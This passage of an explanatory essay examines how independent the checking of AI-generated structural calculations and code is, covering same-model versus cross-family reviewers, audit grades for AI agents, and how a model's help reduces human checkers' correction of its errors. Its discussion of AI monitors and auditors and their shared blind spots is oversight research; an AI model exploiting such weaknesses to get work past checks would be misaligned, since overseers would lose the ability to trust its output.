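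Jiang and colleagues then tested the designs against recorded earthquakes, ten-minute series of wind speeds, and a rule that a beam's clear span must be at least four times its depth, none of which the search had used. Only 24% to 36% of PE-Loop's designs passed every test. The beam rule caused many of the failures because the search favoured thick columns, which left short spans between them and came with deep beams. When Jiang and colleagues added the rule to the search with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of designs passing the basic limits fell from 91% to 62%, but the share passing every test rose from 36% to 45%.

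The solver had made no mistake, but nobody had given the search the missing rule. Its scope was too narrow, like that of the Florida bridge review. The earthquake and wind tests have a similar limit because they use the same physical model of the building as the search. A false assumption in that model would affect the design and every later test.

The pass rates also don't count errors in reading drawings. PE-Loop received some buildings as sketches or photographs, but Jiang and colleagues always tested the design on the building's true shape, to keep reading errors separate from design errors. On a real project, the solver would analyse whatever shape the language model had read from the drawing.

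Some systems use two model families without having one check the other. Geng, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*, used GPT-OSS 120B to work out the geometry of a frame and Llama-3.3 70B to translate it into commands for the program SAP2000. The results were within 1% of those from hand-built models in an average of 90% of runs. The system checks for inconsistent connections, but if the first model left out a load, the second would translate the incomplete description. Someone reading a project record that listed both models could wrongly conclude that one had checked the other.

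### A language model in the solver's place

Jiang and colleagues also tested having a language model, instead of the solver, decide whether to accept a design. They took 60 of the buildings and ran each three times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the designer. The judging model saw the brief, the limits and the proposed dimensions, but no solver results. The solver then tested the accepted designs. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

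| Who accepted the design | Accepted, of 180 | Complied | Did not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the designer's own model | 89 | 37 | 52 (58%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model from the same family | 72 | 31 | 41 (57%) |

Neither language model was a usable checker, but shared weights may not be the reason. A person would also need to do an analysis to tell from a list of dimensions whether a building would sway too much in an earthquake, so an unrelated model might have done just as badly.

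Each revision the designer submitted in the loop also gave the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge accepts each wrong design with a probability of 30%, independently of its earlier verdicts, the chance that it accepts one within three wrong submissions is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. A design office that lets a model resubmit until the checker agrees has the same problem, unless somebody also examines the rejected versions.

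The difference between 58% and 57% is weak evidence about independence. The judges did not see the same designs, because each judge's verdicts affected what the designer proposed next. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Jiang and colleagues call a "disjoint" judge, comes from the same model family as the designer, and they did not test a judge from another family. No published experiment appears to have compared same-model and cross-family checks on natural errors in structural calculations.

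Jeon and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence about models from one family. They asked two Gemma 4 models with no special training to choose a calculation method for each of the 20 reliability problems. The smaller model chose an unsuitable method for 12 problems, and the larger one was also wrong on 10 of those 12. Both tended to choose a fast approximate method, even though the prompt included an explanation of when not to use it.

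This habit led the system to underestimate the failure probability of a bridge girder. It chose the approximate method, which treats the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions as straight, although the boundary for this girder was strongly curved. The solver returned a failure probability of 0.12%. Random sampling, which does not need a straight boundary, gave 2.3%, about 19 times as high. The solver had run as intended, so running it again would have given the same answer.

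In this case the smaller model made the unsuitable choice even after training on 150 examples, although the training had raised the number of problems on which it picked the reference type of method from 8 to 13. With so few problems, that improvement could be due to chance. No unrelated model attempted them, so the overlap of 10 in 12 may reflect the problems' difficulty as well as a habit the two Gemma models share.

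### Calculations that run on the wrong structure

In *StructureClaw*, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a calculation runs without trouble but describes the wrong structure. They gave nine language models 50 written requests to analyze beams, trusses, frames and other structures, and ran each request three times per model, for a total of 1,350 runs. The requests contained all the necessary information. Each model had to describe the structure and send the description to a solver. Qin and colleagues compared every joint, member, support, section and load in the description with a reference.

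In the first version of the test, the system could give the model instructions written for the particular type of structure. The researchers then repeated the test with only general instructions.

| Result | Specific instructions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The solver ran and returned results | 1,246 (92%) | 856 (63%) |
| The description matched the reference | 1,136 (84%) | 337 (25%) |
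| The solver's results also matched | 1,128 (84%) | 329 (24%) |

With specific instructions, at least 110 runs produced results for a structure that did not match the reference. With general instructions, at least 519 did, more than half of the runs that produced results. When the description of the structure matched the reference, the results agreed about 99% of the time, so almost all the wrong results came from the description rather than the calculation. The comparison was strict, however, and an engineer might accept some of the mismatches as reasonable alternatives.

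With specific instructions, GPT-5.5 matched the reference in 91% of runs, GLM-5.2 in 98% and MiniMax-M3 in 51%. GPT-5.5 also completed every required step correctly in 91% of runs with those instructions, but in only 36% with general ones. A newer model with a solver can therefore be very reliable on a well-specified task, but its results depend heavily on the instructions.

Drawings were harder than text. In tests with images and computer drawings, six combinations of models recognised the type of structure in 80% of runs but produced a matching description in only 54%. The best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 81%. GPT-5 had read all five drawings correctly in the magazine's comparison, but those were simple sketches of single problems.

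The models asked for important information in 96% of the runs where it was obviously missing. Missing floor finishes are less obvious because the permanent load still has a value, 7 kN/m, so there is no blank field to prompt a question.

Qin and colleagues carefully checked their reference results. They solved each structure at least twice in OpenSees, changing the order of the parts and the numerical method. They also confirmed that the forces balanced, compared results for simple beams with textbook formulae, and had a separately written program recalculate all 53 two-dimensional structures. These tests protect well against a faulty solver. But they all start from the same description of the structure, so a load missing from that description would be missing from every recalculation.

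### Checks that could expose each error

The beam example shows which checks do more than repeat the designer's assumptions.

| Check | Digits swapped (126) | Finishes left out (144) | Ends taken as fixed (108) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver run with the designer's inputs | Yes | No | No |
| Recalculation from the brief | Yes | If the checker includes the finishes | If the checker lets the ends rotate |
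| Equilibrium of the beam alone | Yes | No | No |
| Equilibrium with the rest of the building | Yes | If a separate estimate of the floor's weight includes them | If the supports cannot take the end moments |
| Fresh reading of the drawings | No | If the drawings show the finishes | If the drawings show the connections |
| Different idealisation of the ends | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human reviewer | If the reviewer repeats the sum | If the reviewer asks what the floor is made of | If the reviewer looks at the connections |

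A recalculation from the brief is independent only to the extent that the checker's structural assumptions are. If the same model wrongly assumes fixed ends in both sessions, giving each session a solver makes the two results agree more closely but doesn't correct the error.

Equilibrium is a quick test of the arithmetic. For this beam, the moment at mid-span plus the moment at the ends must equal wL²/8, or 162 kNm. The result with swapped digits fails, because 126 + 0 is not 162. A beam with fixed ends passes, because 54 kNm at mid-span plus 108 kNm at the ends is 162 kNm. The beam without finishes also passes, because its moment is correct for the smaller load.

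The test can catch more errors when the checker follows the forces into the rest of the building. The supports of the correctly loaded beam carry 216 kN in total, but the calculation without finishes gives 192 kN. A checker who has separately estimated the weight of the floor could notice the missing 24 kN. Fixed ends also pass a moment of 108 kNm into each support. If the column calculation doesn't include that moment, the two calculations are inconsistent.

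The checker should list the floor layers and describe the connections before seeing the calculation, so that the designer's figures don't influence its reading. A second session of the same model may still misread the same details as the designer. The checker also needs the architect's drawings, because the structural set may not show the floor finishes.

An idealisation is the simplified version of a structure that an engineer analyses, for example with ends that rotate freely or not at all. Analysing the beam with each of these end conditions gives moments of 162 and 108 kNm. The checker does not need to know in advance which is right, because the large difference shows that the design depends on the connections, and somebody then has to look at them. The same approach would have helped with the bridge girder, where the approximate method and random sampling gave very different answers.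 However, changing the idealisation does not reveal that the weight of finishes was left out, because both versions use the same incomplete load.

A human reviewer can make all these comparisons, but may also accept a calculation sheet's assumptions because it looks tidy. If a solver has already confirmed the arithmetic, the reviewer's time is better spent on the loads, supports and connections. A person can also ask about changes that the documents don't record. If the client has switched the floor from carpet to stone since the architect drew it, the brief and drawings may still support 144 kNm, and so may checks by two different language models. The reviewer will find the missing load only by asking what floor the client now plans to lay.

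## Degrees of independence and how to test a pair

Two firms that sign a check certificate may still use the same language model. A designer and checker can be separate in some respects and not in others, so calling them simply "independent" or "not independent" is too imprecise.

### Six parts of independence

A designer and checker can have separate sessions, information, models, tools, source data and organisations. The table compares three ways of checking the 6 m beam. In the first, the designer pastes the finished sheets into a new chat with the same model. In the second, another firm recalculates the beam from the brief, using the same model and solver. In the third, a colleague of the designer gives the brief to a model from another family, which uses a different solver.

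| Part | New chat | Second firm, same model | Same firm, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Information given | Includes the designer's sheets | Brief only | Brief only |
| Model | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| Tools | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| Source data | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Organisation | Shared | Separate | Shared |

If the model recalls a load factor incorrectly, the error can get past the first two checks. The colleague doing the third check is more likely to catch it, but may have the same manager and deadline as the designer. If the brief wrongly calls a file store an office, all three checks will assume the wrong use for the room.

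Separate tools can catch some errors without a second model. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends property tests for programs written by an AI agent. The programmer states a rule that should always hold, such as "an account balance never falls below zero", and a program tries thousands of generated inputs to find one that breaks it. These inputs do not carry the bias of the agent that wrote the code. For a program that analyses beams by ordinary elastic theory, one such rule is that doubling every load doubles every moment.

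That rule would expose many faults in the program, but it would miss a load that omits the floor finishes, because the rule still holds for that beam. The rule can also be wrong, especially if the model that produced the design writes it. Osmani makes a similar point about tests of single functions, which can pass while the finished feature fails because the agent's code and the test are both based on a misunderstanding of the task.

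The information a checker receives also affects what it can find. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) used language models to judge the actions of AI agents in a simulated patient record system. The paper recommends showing judges the record system's responses as well as the agent's answer or reasoning, much as a structural checker needs the solver's own output. Adding more judges helped little because their errors largely overlapped. Combining six judges raised the score for distinguishing wrong actions from right ones from 0.81 to 0.85. The wrong actions were planted, so the judges' errors could overlap more or less on naturally occurring ones.

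### Grades for control, components and evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every audit of an AI agent should report three grades, each from 0 to 3, for who controls the auditor, which components the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence.

| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model family and version, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
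| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safety filters or hosting | Logs that the agent cannot change but its operator or provider can |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | Different model family, company and tools; at most a shared cloud service | Signed records that reveal any later change |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor | No shared component that learned from data, and a separate route to the data | Records from protected hardware, which also guards against fabrication at the start |

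The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. Suppose a designer's firm pays another firm for a Category 3 bridge check, and both firms use the same version of the same model with the same tools. The check gets grade 2 for control but grade 0 for shared components, so its overall grade is 0. If the designer's firm will not say which model it used, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1. This cap gives firms a reason to keep the model record that the Institution of Structural Engineers asks for.

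An ordinary program shares no learned components with a language model, but it may read the same faulty data. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade such a program only by the route its data takes. They also warn that the program's author and whoever set up the agent may share a mistaken specification.

Their case for the lowest grade assumes an adversary who wants an undeserved approval and needs to defeat only one of the three protections. Honest errors are not deliberate attempts to get past a check. If a fifth of them come from the shared model and the rest are chance slips, a same-model check may still catch most of them, even though its grade is 0. The higher grades for evidence also matter less when nobody is falsifying records.

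The lowest grade can still summarize an audit reasonably well when errors are honest. In the model that Ghanem and Al-Bander use, an audit reveals a fault only if the evidence contains it, the auditor notices it and the auditor reports it. These probabilities multiply, so one very low value makes detection unlikely. Across all 64 combinations of grades, the lowest grade had a rank correlation of 0.86 with average detection, compared with 0.88 for the product of the three grades and 0.78 for their average.

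A single grade can also hide important differences. In one of their modelled examples, an agent overlooks a duplicate invoice. An outside firm that uses the agent's model family notices 9.9% of such faults and reports nine tenths of those, or 8.9% of all such faults. An internal team that uses a different model and an invoice-matching program notices all of them but reports only 60%. The outside firm gets grade 0 and the internal team gets grade 1. But an audit graded 2 on everything reveals only 45.8% of these faults, less than the internal team's 60%.

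The 9.9% comes from a β of 0.90 for a same-family auditor, which Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed rather than measured. The comparison depends heavily on this value. Under the same formulas with β = 0.3, the outside firm would notice about 65% of the faults and report about 58%, almost as many as the internal team. The scale is therefore more useful as a list of questions about a check than as an estimate of how many errors the check will find.

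None of the three grades covers the scope of the check. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask for a separate statement of whether each observation was complete, what it was meant to cover and what it left out. They cite a register of 3,413 web addresses in which 82 readings may have been partial, 74 of them because they were exactly as long as the program's size limit allowed. A valid signature on such a record proves that nobody changed it, but the end of the page may still be missing. Similarly, the certificate in the Florida bridge review was genuine, but it covered a model that left out the connections.

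### Two approaches to reviewing AI-written code

Software companies have adopted opposite policies on whether a model may review its own work. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and also does most of the reviewing (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). It does so because of the volume of code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that many changes received only a quick skim.

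Each proposed change passes through several checks:

1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh session.
2. Ordinary programs repeat the tests and block the change if any fail.
3. Several agents look for faults in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and a separate review covers security.
4. A classifier estimates the risk and requires approval from no person, one person or two. Some parts of the code always need a person.
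5. Anthropic's staff use the new version before the public does, and the team can quickly switch off or undo a faulty change.

This process uses separate sessions and tools but not a separate model. The developer paddo, who writes about AI programming tools, notes that every reviewer in Anthropic's account is Claude.

From June to September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This did not require human review to grow as fast as the code. But the total number of reversals may still have risen. If the team reversed 50 of 1,000 changes before and 60 of 2,000 afterwards, the share would fall from 5% to 3% while the total rose by 20%.

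The figure also doesn't measure how many errors Claude makes as designer and misses as checker. A change is reversed only after someone notices a problem, so an unnoticed shared error counts as a success. Engineers may also repair a fault with another change instead of reversing the first one. Better tests, a more capable model or smaller changes, among other things, could have lowered the share of reversals. Anthropic could measure shared errors by having both Claude and a model from another family review a random sample of accepted changes again.

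The last step has no equivalent for a completed structure. A software team can release a change to a few users and withdraw it within minutes, but a contractor cannot easily remove a beam after the concrete has set. Without this kind of recovery, an otherwise acceptable miss rate may be far too high.

GitHub's Copilot programming assistant has a feature called Rubber Duck, which asks a second model from a different family to criticise the first model's plans and code. According to GitHub's documentation, the feature runs only if a suitable contrasting model is available. At first a GPT model reviewed Claude's work, and in May GitHub added reviews of GPT's work by Claude (GitHub, 2026).

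GitHub reports that Claude Sonnet with Rubber Duck, a GPT reviewer, closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus. If Sonnet solved 50 of 100 tasks and Opus solved 60, the combination would solve about 57. The reported gain shows that the second review helped, but it could come from the reviewer's ability or from having any second review, rather than from using a different model family. A fair comparison would also give Sonnet a review by another Claude model about as capable as the GPT reviewer.

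In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) logs 51 reviews from everyday work in which Codex, Grok or Gemini checked changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one fault that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. The faults included a refund that the program counted twice and a file path that let one user read another's files.

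These counts are weak evidence of how much a different model contributes, because the log has no same-model control. A second Claude review might have found many of the same faults, since Song's experiment showed that two Claude reviews of the same work find partly different errors. The 51 reviews were also not separate cases, since the serious faults came from about 10 changes, and a single large change accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious fault. Claude had reviewed at medium effort, and a few faults were new because some of the code changed between the reviews. Claude also decided which findings were valid, so it may have dismissed a correct objection because of the same blind spot that caused the error.

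The repeated runs in the same log are more informative because they provide the missing control, which is another attempt by the same model. On one programming task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol omitted one required message in four runs at different effort settings, and Claude Sonnet included it in all 80 of its runs. These examples were selected, so they cannot show how common such errors are. On another task, every model from every company failed.

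### Human checkers who use the designer's model

A human checker has separate memory and training, but may also consult a language model. The Institution's rule for Category 2 and 3 checks forbids the checker from using the designer's model, but a checker in a lower category could ask that model whether a calculation is right.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied how this kind of help affects people's ability to correct a model. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The tasks included checking facts, solving reasoning problems and deciding whether a plan for an AI agent was safe. Three people answered each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer.

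Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of the questions and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The committees were right on 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong. The people made a better second opinion than another strong model did. The correlation between their errors and the models' errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. On questions set aside for testing, at least one member of a human-model pair was right 78% to 79% of the time, compared with 75% for the two models.

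Shi and colleagues then tested two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet gave each person up to three possible answers in random order, with short reasons. In the second, Gemini divided the question into parts, suggested answers to the parts it was confident about, and left the others to the person.

| Committee accuracy | No help | Help from Sonnet | Help from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
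| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the committees corrected far fewer of the errors made by the model that helped them. Of every 100 errors by Sonnet, unaided committees corrected about 37, and committees with Sonnet's help corrected about 21. For a check, this loss matters more than the offsetting gain on questions that the model had answered correctly, which was 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini.

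Giving people a choice of answers did not prevent this. On two of the question sets, Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right. People picking from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on one set and 16% on the other, although they could not see which answer Sonnet preferred. Gemini's help often left the person little to do. On one set, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts.

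Differences between the groups may explain part of Shi and colleagues' result, because they ran the conditions as separate studies and could not establish that they had assigned people at random. The participants were online workers, not engineers, and the questions were ones that models often get wrong. Sonnet and Gemini could search the web when they answered two of the question sets alone, but not when they helped people, so the person did not always see the wrong answer that the model had given alone. Each kind of help came from only one model, so the results do not show whether people would have corrected more of Sonnet's errors if a different model had helped them.

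The size of the fall may not carry over to structural engineering, but the mechanism probably does. An engineer who asks the designer's language model whether 2.5 kN per square metre is right for a room may get a fluent defence of the same mistake. The engineer still works for a separate organisation and has separate knowledge, but may no longer use that knowledge when it is needed.

Independence also depends on how the engineer uses the model. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for a person's judgement before showing any advice. They also cite work by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. A structural checker could write down the loads and supports first, then use a model to find the relevant clauses in the design code. If the checker then changes a figure, the record should show both values so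 a reviewer can see where the model's advice changed the check.

### Collecting errors and running the test

To find out whether a checker can catch a particular designer's errors, a firm has to test the pair on the kind of work the firm does. The test needs errors the designer actually made, because a test with planted errors mainly measures how often the checker misses errors in general.

1. **Collect the errors.** Give the designer problems with established answers and keep every wrong calculation. Two engineers should confirm the answers, with a solver for the arithmetic. The checkers in the test must not decide what counts as an error, because any error they all missed would then disappear from the results.
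2. **Add correct calculations.** These should resemble the wrong ones in length and type. Otherwise a checker could do well by rejecting everything.
3. **Hide the author.** Remove model names and put all the calculations in the same language and layout. If a rewrite is necessary, an engineer should confirm that it has not corrected or explained the error.
4. **Run every checker on every calculation.** Use fresh sessions, the same information and the same tools. Include the designer's own model, a different model of similar ability and, if possible, a human engineer.
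5. **Score the objections.** A checker catches an error only if it identifies the actual fault. The people who score the answers should not know which checker wrote them.

Past incidents are a convenient source of errors. According to paddo, Anthropic turns every past incident into a test for its reviewer and accepts a change to the reviewer only if the score improves. But incidents include only the errors that somebody noticed, so they may leave out the errors that a shared blind spot hides best. New attempts at solved problems avoid this gap. The structural tests by Qin and colleagues produced plenty of suitable material, although an engineer would have to remove the mismatches that are reasonable alternatives.

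The designer's errors show only how the checkers compare on that designer's work. To separate a same-model penalty from a difference in ability, the firm should also collect errors from the second model and make the crossover comparison. It should also have each model review every calculation twice. The firm can then compare two reviews by the same model, the control missing from paddo's log, with one review by each model.

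When a test involves people, the firm should assign engineers at random to work alone, with the designer's model or with a different one, because an engineer who has already seen a calculation cannot check it afresh with a model's help. Each group should also provide the same number of answers. On one question set in an early version of their data, Shi and colleagues had about seven answers per question from unaided people and about three from people with help. The larger committees were more accurate because more people voted, which reversed the apparent effect of the help. On another set, their scoring program discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of their format, compared with 0.08% in one of the groups with help.

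### How many errors the test needs

Suppose that a checker misses 40 of 100 errors. Its true miss rate on similar work may be higher or lower, because another 100 errors would give a somewhat different count. The standard error of the result is

√(0.4 × 0.6/100) = 0.049,

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 30.4% to 49.6%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 31% to 50%. The test therefore cannot distinguish a checker that misses a third of the errors from one that misses almost half.

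Comparing two checkers takes more errors. Suppose that the true miss rates are 40% and 30%, and the firm wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% limit on false positives. If each checker reviews a separate group of errors, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7)/(0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353,

or about 350 errors. A designer that is wrong 10% of the time would have to produce about 7,000 calculations to supply both groups.

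The number falls sharply if both checkers review the same errors and tend to miss the same ones. Only errors that one checker catches and the other misses help to tell the checkers apart.

| Design of the test | Errors needed to tell 40% from 30% |
|---|---|
| Separate errors for each checker | About 350 each, or 700 in total |
| Same errors, with independent misses | About 360 in total |
| Same errors, with only one checker missing 20% of them | About 155 in total |

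In the last row, both checkers miss 25% of the errors, only the weaker one misses another 15%, and only the better one misses another 5%. A pilot test can estimate these shares before the firm pays for a larger test.

The crossover comparison needs a similar total. If the two models disagree on 20% of each designer's errors, about 75 errors from each designer are enough to detect a same-model penalty of 10 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point penalty takes about 310 from each. The comparison of Claude and GPT-5.5 by Xiang and colleagues had far fewer than 75 from each.

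These numbers assume that the errors are independent. If the same load is left out of a hundred beams, that is closer to one error than to a hundred. Suppose 150 errors come from 50 tasks, three from each, and results within a task have a correlation of 0.5. These errors provide about as much information as 75 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of votes. The firm should therefore collect errors from many tasks instead of running a few tasks many times.

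### Counting false alarms

A checker with a lower miss rate can still be worse overall if it rejects more correct designs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 designs are wrong. One checker misses 40% of the wrong designs and rejects 5% of the correct ones, while another misses 30% and rejects 20%. The second checker catches 10 more wrong designs but rejects 135 more correct ones.

| | First checker | Second checker |
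|---|---|---|
| Wrong designs caught | 60 | 70 |
| Correct designs rejected | 45 | 180 |
| Share of objections that are justified | 57% | 28% |

The second checker catches ten more errors, but an engineer has to resolve 135 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile for a bridge but not for a garden wall. The engineer may also get used to false alarms and start dismissing valid objections. Claude judged about one in four findings in paddo's log to be wrong, so somebody had to examine those too.

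A checker that repeats the designer's errors and also raises false alarms can slightly increase the share of accepted designs that are wrong. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an analysis by Toeda that shows this for two successive checks. If 40 wrong and 900 correct designs pass the first check, 4.3% of the accepted designs are wrong. A second check that misses the same 40 and rejects 45 correct designs raises the share to 4.5%, unless somebody reinstates those 45.

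A small sample of correct calculations can make false alarms look rarer than they are. If a checker raises no false alarms in 60 correct calculations, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 5%, because a checker with that rate has a 4.6% chance of raising none (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). The firm should therefore report the number of correct calculations as well as the rate.

The results apply only to the models, instructions and tools in the test. After an update to either model, the firm should repeat the test with some new problems, because the new version may have learned the published answers to the old ones.
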